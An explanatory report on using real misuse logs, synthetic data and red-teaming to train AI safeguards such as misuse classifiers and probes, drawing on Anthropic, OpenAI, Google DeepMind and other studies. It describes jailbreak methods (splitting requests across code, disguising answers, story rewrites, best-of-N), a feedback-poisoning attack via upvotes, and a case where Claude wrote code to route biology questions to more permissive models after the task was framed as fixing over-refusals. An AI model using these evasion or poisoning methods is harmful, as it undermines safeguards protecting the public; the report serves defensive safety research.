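# Real-world jailbreak and misuse logs as training data for AI safeguards

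## What misuse logs are and where safeguards can use them

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, try to stop people from using those models to do harm, mainly through three safeguards. *Refusal training* fine-tunes the model (trains it further on chosen examples) to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. A *misuse classifier* scores conversations for harm, and is either a separate model or a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity. *Abuse monitoring* means finding, investigating and banning abusive accounts, usually across many conversations and after the fact.

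All three safeguards can learn from real or made-up attacks. Real attacks reach a provider through *live traffic*, which is all the conversations users have with a deployed model, including harmless ones (some papers call it production traffic). A *misuse log* is a stored record of a real user's attempt to get harmful help from a deployed model, including the model's replies and any account data kept with it. Some people would like to keep these records out of training, for reasons worth considering. How much the safeguards would lose without the records depends on what they use them for.

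### One request, three safeguards

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) recounts what happened after someone asked Claude for help with a grant application in May 2026. The project would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus with no licensed treatment, in ways relevant to how it spreads and escapes the immune system.

The safeguard closest to the model is its own training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how policy staff and fine-tuning teams decide together what Claude should decline. When tests or detection systems find harmful answers, the teams may change the reward models (which grade answers during training) or the standing instructions that Claude receives with each conversation. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains ChatGPT to refuse help with planning violence but to discuss violence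 for historical or educational purposes without giving operational detail.

Anthropic credits its biological safety classifier with the block in the chikungunya case. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such system at Anthropic works. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum over the main model's internal activity, scores every exchange while the model is still writing. If the score passes a threshold, a second, larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted mix of the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. The team tested the system on live traffic for a month in *shadow deployment*, meaning that nobody acted on its results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

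Anthropic's staff opened an investigation because the application named a military research institute, even though the classifier had stopped every exchange connected with the request. They found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through US infrastructure and hid the content by using *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the provider does not store the customer's conversations. Its developers had also used Claude through resellers and fake accounts outside that arrangement, which is presumably why investigators had conversations to read.

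Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and governments, but the operator was back within days. The rebuilt platform sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described the task as fixing excessive refusals. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm. Anyone who labels this log "harmful" is judging from context, much of which is outside the text of the request.

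Anthropic then uses investigators' findings to improve its defences, including classifiers, policies and product safeguards, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. OpenAI has a similar process. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained reviewers read it alongside the surrounding messages and the account's past behaviour. The reviewers can ban the user, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

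### Real attacks and made-up ones

The chikungunya request was fairly plain, but many attackers disguise theirs. A *jailbreak* is a way of wording or arranging a request so that a model gives help it was trained to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues describe one kind that scatters the pieces of a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, then asks the model to reassemble and answer it. A *universal jailbreak* works for most harmful questions in a domain, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works once.

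Providers can also get jailbreak attempts from red-teaming and synthetic data, without waiting for users to invent them. In *red-teaming*, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses; they may be paid or volunteer, human or automated. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get the final system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a jailbreak that got all eight answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. *Synthetic data* consists of training examples that a language model writes on request. It is cheap and plentiful, but its coverage depends on what the person requesting it thought of.

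### Two ways for a classifier to be wrong

A classifier's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags, and its *false negative rate* is the share of harmful items it misses. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item.

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 conversations in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. With a low threshold, it might flag 5% of the harmless conversations and miss 20 of the harmful ones, a false negative rate of 20%. It would then raise 4,995 false alarms and 80 correct flags. Because harmful conversations are so rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Raising the threshold until the false positive rate is 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about 100, but the classifier might then miss 40 harmful conversations instead of 20.

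Measuring the false positive rate requires conversations known to be harmless, and measuring the false negative rate requires known attacks. Shadow deployment alone supplies neither. The 0.05% flag rate in Cunningham and colleagues' trial includes both correct and mistaken flags, so at most 5 in every 10,000 exchanges were false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many attacks went unflagged.

### Five jobs for a log

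A log can supply examples of attacks or of harmless use, help set a classifier's threshold, serve as a test set, or show which harms exist. These uses are easy to confuse, but they require quite different data.

Misuse logs could supply attack examples for detectors, and the choice of examples can greatly affect what a detector catches. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that read the internal activity of four small open models. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. The team replaced 200 of the harmful ones with prompts in the style of a single family of jailbreaks, which attach a specially built string of text to the request. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to between 72.7% and 76.2%,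 depending on the version of the swap. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell, and the average for the others dropped from 47.2% to 13.8% or less. New attack examples can therefore close one gap completely, but they can also open others. The examples in this study came from published attacks rather than misuse logs.

A classifier also needs examples of harmless use, such as a virologist working on a vaccine, to learn what not to flag. These conversations are ordinary live traffic, not strictly misuse logs, but a rule against training on deployed conversations would cover them too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest data "more representative of production traffic" as one way future work could improve classifiers, but they did not test it.

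**Setting the threshold.** The evidence for using real conversations is much firmer here. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, so that 5% of harmless prompts would trigger it. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. MTK wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a safeguard was trained or, as here, adjusted on and the data it receives in use. Equally small samples of ToxicChat gave better thresholds, so the small number of Dolly prompts was not the cause.

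Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also showed that the earlier detection figures had been too high. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. Setting the threshold this way required only harmless messages, with no attacks among them, and a public collection was enough.

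**Misuse logs could serve as a test set.** A fair test uses attacks the classifier was not trained on. For one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 red-team exchanges, all from testers whose work had never gone into classifier training. Misuse logs have an advantage over such exchanges because the attackers picked their own goals. But someone has to find the attacks first, and a provider most easily finds the ones its existing systems already flag. A test set built from flagged logs would make those systems look better than they are.

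Misuse logs can show safeguard developers which harms exist. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had most feared. Anthropic similarly says that biology evaluations give evidence of what a model can do but cannot show that anybody would use it to build a weapon. A red-teamer could have written the chikungunya request, but it is hard to see how one would have thought of the platform behind it, whose developers were checking that sensitive prompts never reached Claude.

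A safeguard may need logs for one of these jobs and not for another. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, used largely synthetic exchanges for training and a written constitution that defined in advance which harms counted. For most comparisons, the team set thresholds so that classifiers would flag 0.1% of WildChat, another public collection of real users' chats. Red-teamers supplied the attacks for testing, and the team finally used Anthropic's own live traffic to measure how often the finished system would step in.

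### Why anyone would leave logs out

Privacy is the most obvious reason. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. They worry that a conversation draws out more context than a search box does, and that it can include health details or uploaded documents. Misuse logs are a delicate case because they also contain the conversations of people a classifier flagged by mistake.

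If a provider trains on what users send, a user can also poison the data deliberately to change the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this using only prompts and thumbs-up votes. The attacker cannot write the model's answer, so they tell the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails. They then upvote the false statement whenever it appears. After the provider trains on these votes, the model is more likely to give the false statement, even when other people ask a plain question. The same method made a model more likely to write insecure code.

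The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One person could hardly poison that share of a large provider's data, although Hillel and colleagues cite work suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion. Votes also give an attacker unusually direct influence, whereas an attacker has to fool the reviewers when they decide which logs count as harmful.

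The remaining, less familiar concern is that a deployed model could shape its successor, because logs contain the model's replies as well as users' messages, and the provider may train the next model on them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, named the general phenomenon, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. Their example is a content recommender whose choices alter what users like or drive some away, so the next round of data partly reflects the recommender. They also showed, in a toy environment, that some learning methods learn to improve their scores by changing the users.

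Research on language models finds that such loops can have different effects. In the experiments of *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), each new model learned from a growing pool of human text and earlier models' output. Political bias shrank, grew or reversed, depending on the lean of the human text. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites studies in which repeated training on generated text degraded models, and others in which fresh or accumulated human data kept the process stable. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones. Applying any of this to misuse logs is an extrapolation. A provider can weaken the loop by replacing the bad replies in a log before training on it, but the old model will still have influenced what users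 asked next.

### Three exclusion rules

Storing a conversation and training on it are separate decisions. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, in best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a wish to train on business customers' data played no part in the policy. A rule for excluding logs could therefore bar training on them while still allowing storage, or it could bar both.

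- *Model-only exclusion* keeps deployed conversations out of the model's own fine-tuning but lets classifiers and investigators use them.
- *All-training exclusion* keeps deployed conversations out of the training of classifiers too, while staff and monitors may still read them.
- *No retention* means that the provider does not store conversations at all, so nobody can train on them or review them later.

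The worry about a model shaping its successor applies mainly to fine-tuning the model itself. Poisoned data can also affect a classifier if it learns from live traffic. Users who object to the company keeping their conversations at all will be satisfied only if it doesn't store them.

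## Classifiers trained on live traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest published account of a classifier built from live traffic. It describes the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for harmful content. The paper is dated, since it predates ChatGPT and its classifier had no category for weapons or hacking. But later accounts give less detail about how live conversations are used in training, and they rarely measure the effect of including them.

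The classifier was a small GPT model with eight outputs, each scoring one category. Five categories were broad (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment). The other three covered the worst cases: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens violence, and extremely graphic violence.

### How the loop worked

Each round began with a large random draw from live traffic. The team masked anything that might identify a person and scored every sample with the latest version of the classifier. Three sampling methods then ran in parallel to choose what people would label:

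- One picked samples at random, so that part of the training data still looked like ordinary traffic.
- Another picked at random among samples that scored above a threshold in some category, since these were likely to be harmful.
- The last picked the samples the classifier was least certain about, with scores closest to 0.5.

Using a model's own scores to choose its next training examples is called *active learning*. The team pooled the three selections and reweighted them using the samples' metadata, so that a group 100 times larger than another got only 10 times the weight. After people labelled the chosen samples, the team retrained the classifier and used it to score the next draw.

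Because harmful samples were rare, an annotator who marked everything harmless would agree with an auditor nearly all the time, so plain agreement rates were useless for checking labels. For each category, auditors instead reviewed 10 samples that annotators had marked as harmful and 10 that the classifier rated above 50%. The team also split the training data in half from time to time, trained a classifier on each half and had it score the other. They flagged samples whose score contradicted the label and audited some of them. If more than 30% of the audited samples were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged samples.

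### What active learning gained

To test the sampling strategy, Markov and colleagues ran the loop twice, once with active learning and once with purely random selection. Both runs started from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the team trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 samples of live traffic, picked about 2,000 of them to label, and added these to the training set.

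About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning had at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Active learning made every category 10 to 22 times more common. Self-harm rose from 0.09% of samples to 1.85%, and threatening hate rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, the 22-fold increase mentioned in the paper's introduction.

That top figure is uncertain because it rests on very few examples. Three rounds of 2,000 make 6,000 labels, so if the percentages cover all three rounds, the 0.03% from random sampling is about two examples of threatening hate, against about 40 with active learning. One more example in the random sample would have cut the multiplier to around 13. The general result is much more reliable, since all eight categories improved at least tenfold.

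The paper also reports that active learning improved the classifier's performance up to tenfold on rare categories, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. AUPRC summarises the two across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores about as high as the share of harmful items in the data, which for self-harm is close to zero. A tenfold improvement is only possible from a score of 0.1 or less, so the classifier must have performed poorly on those categories before active learning.

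### The arithmetic of rare events

Among the user prompts OpenAI sampled, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included threatening hate. At that rate, finding 1,000 examples of self-harm by labelling prompts at random would take about 2.5 million labels. If the 22-fold gain held, about 114,000 would be enough.

But the paper's highest multiplier, 22, is for threatening hate. For self-harm it was 20.6, so collecting 1,000 examples with active learning would take about 121,000 labels. Threatening hate is rarer, so 1,000 examples would take 5.9 million random labels, or about 264,000 with active learning. The gain may not last for a collection this large, because the classifier might find the obvious cases first.

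Active learning reduces how many prompts people have to read, but not how many the provider has to collect. On average, 2.5 million prompts contain 1,000 examples of self-harm, and the classifier has to score every prompt. In practice, finding 1,000 takes more prompts than that, because the selection misses most of the examples in the pool. At the random run's rate of 0.09%, each pool of 500,000 prompts contained about 450 examples of self-harm, but the 2,000 prompts chosen for labelling included only about 37.

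OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a similar figure, estimating that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The 2022 figure used a different definition, so the two do not show a trend. At the 2025 rate, finding 1,000 examples would still require labelling about 2 million randomly sampled messages.

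### Could other data have done the job?

Markov and colleagues trained classifiers on three datasets and tested them all on live traffic. The first dataset had about 90,000 public examples from academic collections and web pages. The second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the first, and the third added 60,000 labelled samples of live traffic to the second. The team also tried a method that used unlabelled live traffic. The table gives AUPRC for five of the eight categories, averaged over three training runs.

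| Category | Public data | Public + synthetic | Public + synthetic + labelled live | Public + unlabelled live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 | 0.730 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 | 0.491 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 | 0.643 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 | 0.281 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 | 0.453 |

Public academic datasets transferred poorly to live traffic. Live samples were usually much longer than the posts and encyclopedia text in those datasets, and they often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. The classifier also learned misleading cues from the academic data. Internal testers found that it gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of the hateful examples in that data were short tweets.

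Curated synthetic data raised the classifier's score on hate from 0.417 to 0.551. Many of these examples came from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which the team filled with either a real group of people or an object such as a black blanket. The pairs taught the classifier that neither the insult nor the word "black" is hateful by itself. The synthetic data barely changed the score for self-harm, and the score for graphic violence fell.

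The quality of synthetic data mattered more than the quantity. The team had a language model write twice as many examples as there were in the labelled data, and counted an example as harmful if its prompt had asked for harmful text. Adding this data made the classifier worse, but small synthetic sets that people had checked and labelled improved some rare categories. The team also used synthetic text when they had no self-harm examples, generating the first ones by prompting GPT-3 with randomly chosen details, such as who the narrator was and a word that had to appear.

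Labelled live traffic brought by far the largest improvement in four of the five categories. It isn't clear which part of the traffic was responsible, because the 60,000 samples contained both harmful and harmless text and the team did not train on either alone. The results therefore don't show how much performance would drop if only misuse logs were excluded and ordinary conversations were kept. The third dataset was also bigger than the others, but 69,000 synthetic examples had little effect on results in the self-harm category, which suggests that size alone does not explain a jump from 0.086 to 0.621.

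The results with unlabelled traffic suggest that some of what a classifier gains from live traffic is familiarity with how users write. The team trained the classifier on labelled public data and trained a second network to distinguish public text from live text using the classifier's internal features. The classifier was also trained to make that distinction harder, which pushed it towards features that work in both settings. The 100,000 live samples needed no harm labels. This method alone raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281, and for graphic violence it did slightly better than adding all the synthetic and labelled live data. For self-harm, though, more than half of the improvement came only once the training set included labelled live samples.

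### A second test, on chatbot conversations

OpenAI's 2022 traffic was mostly text for a model to continue, and its test data is private. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the same question on a public dataset of messages sent to an online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Of the 10,166 messages in the final dataset, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts.

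The team fine-tuned a small language model, RoBERTa, on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat messages held back from training. The version trained on six older toxicity datasets combined found 37.2% of the toxic messages, and half of its flags were correct. The version trained on ToxicChat found 68.7%, and 75.9% of its flags were correct. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 42.7 and 72.1. The gap was much wider on jailbreaks, where the first version detected 5.1% and the second detected 83.5%.

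ConvAbuse, a collection of abusive messages to earlier conversational systems, was the closest match among the older datasets. Training on it alone gave an F1 of 51.6, better than training on the combination, although results varied a lot between runs. A classifier trained on ToxiGen, another older dataset, caught 80% of jailbreaks, but only a fifth of its flags were correct.

Training and test messages came from the same demo in the same two weeks. These conditions are about as favourable as live data allows, since a provider that trains on this month's traffic has to classify next month's. To save labour, the team also filtered out test messages that scored very low on Perspective, an older toxicity detector, and counted them as harmless. In a trial, this filter removed only one of 48 toxic messages, but 48 is too few to show much about how it handles unusual ones.

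OpenAI's moderation service found 11.7% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat, even though it had been trained on live traffic. This is probably partly because Lin and colleagues defined toxicity differently from OpenAI. Still, training on live traffic from one product evidently doesn't guarantee good performance on another.

### The detector chooses its own lessons

Active learning is inherently prone to missing harmful text that the current classifier scores as safe. Two of OpenAI's three sampling methods relied on the classifier's scores, so they mostly found text that resembled harmful text it already detected, or text near its decision threshold. If the classifier gave a new kind of attack a score of 0.01, only the random sample could include it.

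The random sample is too small to solve this problem, even though it gives every prompt the same chance of selection whatever its score. Suppose a new form of abuse appears in one prompt in 100,000. If all 2,000 labels in a round were random, the chance of including even one example would be about 2%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 random labels, and one example is not much to train on. A random sample works well for measuring how common familiar harms are and for finding blind spots that involve a lot of traffic.

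The social platform Pinterest uses detector scores more carefully to find rare content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that favors posts with high risk scores or many views but gives every post some chance of selection. The system records each post's chance, so it can correct the bias afterwards by counting a post that was ten times as likely to be selected a tenth as much. Over a year of daily use, this sampling method put 6 to 11 times more violating posts in the sample for the same number of labels.

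The purpose is to estimate how much harmful content users see, rather than to train a detector, and the correction works well for that. When the team made the risk scores worse in a simulation, the estimates stayed accurate on average and only became less precise. But reweighting cannot supply examples missing from the sample. If the detector gives a kind of post very low scores, the sample will contain few or no posts of that kind, and any that do appear will get such large weights that the estimate will vary widely from sample to sample.

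A second detector with different training can find some of what the first one misses. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, used this approach on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the authors work. Ash has a separate classifier for suicide and self-harm risk, trained on real usage instead of examples developers had made up. The team had another language model judge 20,000 random conversations four times each, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not.

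Clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. The classifier had caught another 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged, but clinicians did not check these. If all 456 were genuine, the classifier found about 85% of the real cases among the judge's flags. The consequences of the misses were mild because the chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases.

One user had worked out a private code with the chatbot Ash, in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered help. The classifier could not have learned the code from other people's conversations.

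The judge can miss cases too, so clinicians also read 600 randomly selected conversations without knowing how either system had assessed them. They found six cases of risk. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each. With only six cases, however, the judge's true detection rate could be as low as 54%. The sample contained no failures by the chatbot, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. That rate would mean 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations, where the audit found three.

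### What has changed since 2022

Language models can now do much of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues use one to label more than a million posts a day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. A language model also drafted the initial labels for the moderation benchmark in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), which draws 1,500 examples from a live safety system.

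Automated labelling weakens the case for active learning, because a system with Pinterest's capacity could label 2.5 million random prompts in under three days. The obstacle is now false positives. In the sample of 600 conversations, the judge that Stamatis and colleagues used wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 2.5 million prompts would produce about 21,000 false alarms alongside up to 1,000 real cases of self-harm. People would have to read some 22,000 prompts to sort them out, about a fifth of the 114,000 that active learning would need. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, they would have to read only about 3,500. The selection problem would remain in a different form, since people would see only the prompts that the labelling model flagged.

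Classifiers can now also apply a written policy without first learning it from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that read the policy along with the content, reason about both and give a verdict. A developer can therefore change the policy without retraining the models. OpenAI based them on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool trained to match human experts' judgments on policy questions.

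*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the two models, given a short handwritten policy, reached F1 scores of 79% to 80% on the ToxicChat test, and that Safety Reasoner reached 81%. The small classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on ToxicChat itself reached 72%. The comparison is rough, because the data had been public for two years and the newer models may have seen it in training. But it suggests that a capable model can make up for a good deal of missing live data.

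OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. For areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. Messages that these classifiers miss never reach Safety Reasoner, which might have identified them correctly.

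Google DeepMind used live traffic differently, as a source of harmless examples rather than attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The harmless training data included random user traffic with personal details removed. Cybersecurity experts curated the short attack prompts, and the longer attack conversations were synthetic, like most of the exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues trained on.

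The Gemini team valued harmless traffic because their priority was to avoid disturbing ordinary users. When they set the probe's threshold, they weighted false alarms on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They also trained the probe on traffic from one Google product and tested it on traffic from another, to see whether it would work in a different setting. The probe they chose wrongly flagged 0.7% of everyday coding prompts.

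The probe did less well on attacks, missing 8.6% of short, plain attack prompts and 42.5% of those that Gemini had rewritten as stories to hide their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given a detection prompt but no special training for the task, missed 20.7% of the disguised attacks, so a better detector can catch some of the attacks the probe missed without any new data. Kramár and colleagues did not train a probe with real users' attacks added, or one with the live traffic removed, so their results don't show how much either change would matter.

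## Classifiers trained on synthetic data and red-teaming

The best evidence that a classifier can work without training on real attacks comes from Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on examples that language models wrote from a set of rules. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system but generated training data the same way. Sharma and colleagues collected even their ordinary harmless text from outside contractors, whereas OpenAI's moderation classifier learned what harmless use looks like from live traffic.

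### From written rules to a trained classifier

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, are lists of forbidden and permitted topics in plain language. The published example covers chemical weapons and forbids help with acquiring, making, formulating or delivering any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The much longer list of permitted topics ranges from cooking to the chemistry of fireworks. It also includes serious crimes such as ransomware attacks, because this classifier only needs to detect chemical weapons.

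Sharma and colleagues turned the lists into a classifier in four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests on the topics in both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
2. The team multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks, which is a form of automated red-teaming.
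4. The team adds the contractors' harmless text and fine-tunes a language model on the whole collection to tell harmful from harmless.

Synthetic data avoids the search for rare examples that made OpenAI's labelling so laborious. The team knows what each example is about because it asked for that topic, so a thousand requests about nerve agents are no harder to produce than a thousand about soap.

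Including examples of permitted topics improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, even though the training data contained the contractors' harmless text with or without them. This is probably because the threshold has to be high enough to avoid blocking harmless requests. If a classifier gives household chemistry high scores, the threshold must go up, and more attacks then score below it.

Generated labels can also be wrong. Automated red-teaming produced both attacks and supposedly harmless requests, but some of the supposedly harmless ones were very close to forbidden topics. Including them made the training data noisier, so the team didn't use this source to train its chemical-weapons classifiers.

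### What red-teamers managed to break

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours, though that estimate is very uncertain. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have released it to users.

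The next version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it stopped more than 95% of jailbreaks built with techniques the team had kept out of the training data, while the model's own refusal training stopped 14%. Anthropic later reported that a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against this first generation of classifiers.

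Cunningham and colleagues then invited red-teamers to attack their own implementation of the 2025 design, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Two broad kinds of attack worked. One split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and the other disguised the answer so that the output classifier, which didn't receive the question, would classify it as harmless.

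The remedy was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. The team needed no special training data for it, because the existing input classifier worked well in this role. The team used what it learned from the red-teamers in designing the system.

The table compares the tested systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

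| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, reimplemented | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to discover. No attack on that system got all eight questions answered, but four attacks on the reimplemented 2025 design did.

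The final system has the lowest discovery rate, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is the strongest. At the 2025 design's rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt were independent, they would have had a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference in rate between the final system and the two-stage version could easily be due to chance.

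The two-stage version also shows that a bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks. No participant reported a jailbreak that got full answers to all eight questions, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system faced only about a third as many attempts. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that one automated attack got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, depending on which model the classifier protected.

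These classifiers make attacks harder and slower, but they don't stop the most capable attackers. Training on misuse logs probably would not have changed this, because the worst failures were found by specialists attacking the system, and a provider can hire specialists.

### Where real people come in

Bug bounty records resemble misuse logs because they show real people trying hard to get forbidden help from a model. The main differences are that participants have agreed to take part and the company chooses their questions. The records can also be more informative. In their later programmes, Cunningham and colleagues required participants to document how they developed their attacks, and set terms for storing and using the data.

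Bounties cost little compared with training a model. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in total and received 113 jailbreak reports. But money influences what people look for. Many of the best reports in that programme succeeded by exploiting the automated grader, for example with very long answers that gained points through sheer volume. Anthropic later raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions.

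The training data probably included some red-team exchanges, which would explain why Cunningham and colleagues limited their test set to testers whose work was not used in training. The data is therefore mostly synthetic, but perhaps not entirely. The paper does not give the amount of red-team data. The team also used internal red-teaming to help set a threshold, adjusting the first stage of the two-stage version until it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's own collections.

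Both teams used WildChat, a set of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, for harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on extra refusals. The strictest limit was 0.5 percentage points, for WildChat conversations with several turns. The limits were looser for single questions and for a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

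Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a flag rate of 0.1% on WildChat, which contains conversations with another company's chatbot. When the reimplemented 2025 design and the single classifier later ran on Anthropic's live traffic, they flagged 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. The thresholds set on WildChat were therefore roughly right for Anthropic's traffic, with somewhat fewer interruptions than planned.

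A provider still needs its own traffic to measure how often a classifier will interrupt its users. The final system's shadow deployment in December 2025 used live traffic only to count flags, not to train the classifier.

### How much the false alarms fell

Anthropic describes the new flag rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. This comparison is too generous. The older figure was the rise in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 conversations), using a classifier for chemical weapons alone. The newer figure is the share of all exchanges flagged by a system that covers the whole CBRN domain, including any correct flags.

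A fairer baseline is the 0.073% flag rate that the newer paper's table lists for the reimplemented 2025 design. The final system flagged about a third less than that, but slightly more than either intermediate version. Its clearest advantage is that it needs less than a twentieth of the extra computing power the reimplemented design used.

A classifier that rarely blocks harmless requests overall can still block them often for a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked 3.4% of them in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science problems, the false positive rate was 26%. Larger classifiers generally did better on these questions, so the smaller ones' weak grasp of chemistry was part of the problem.

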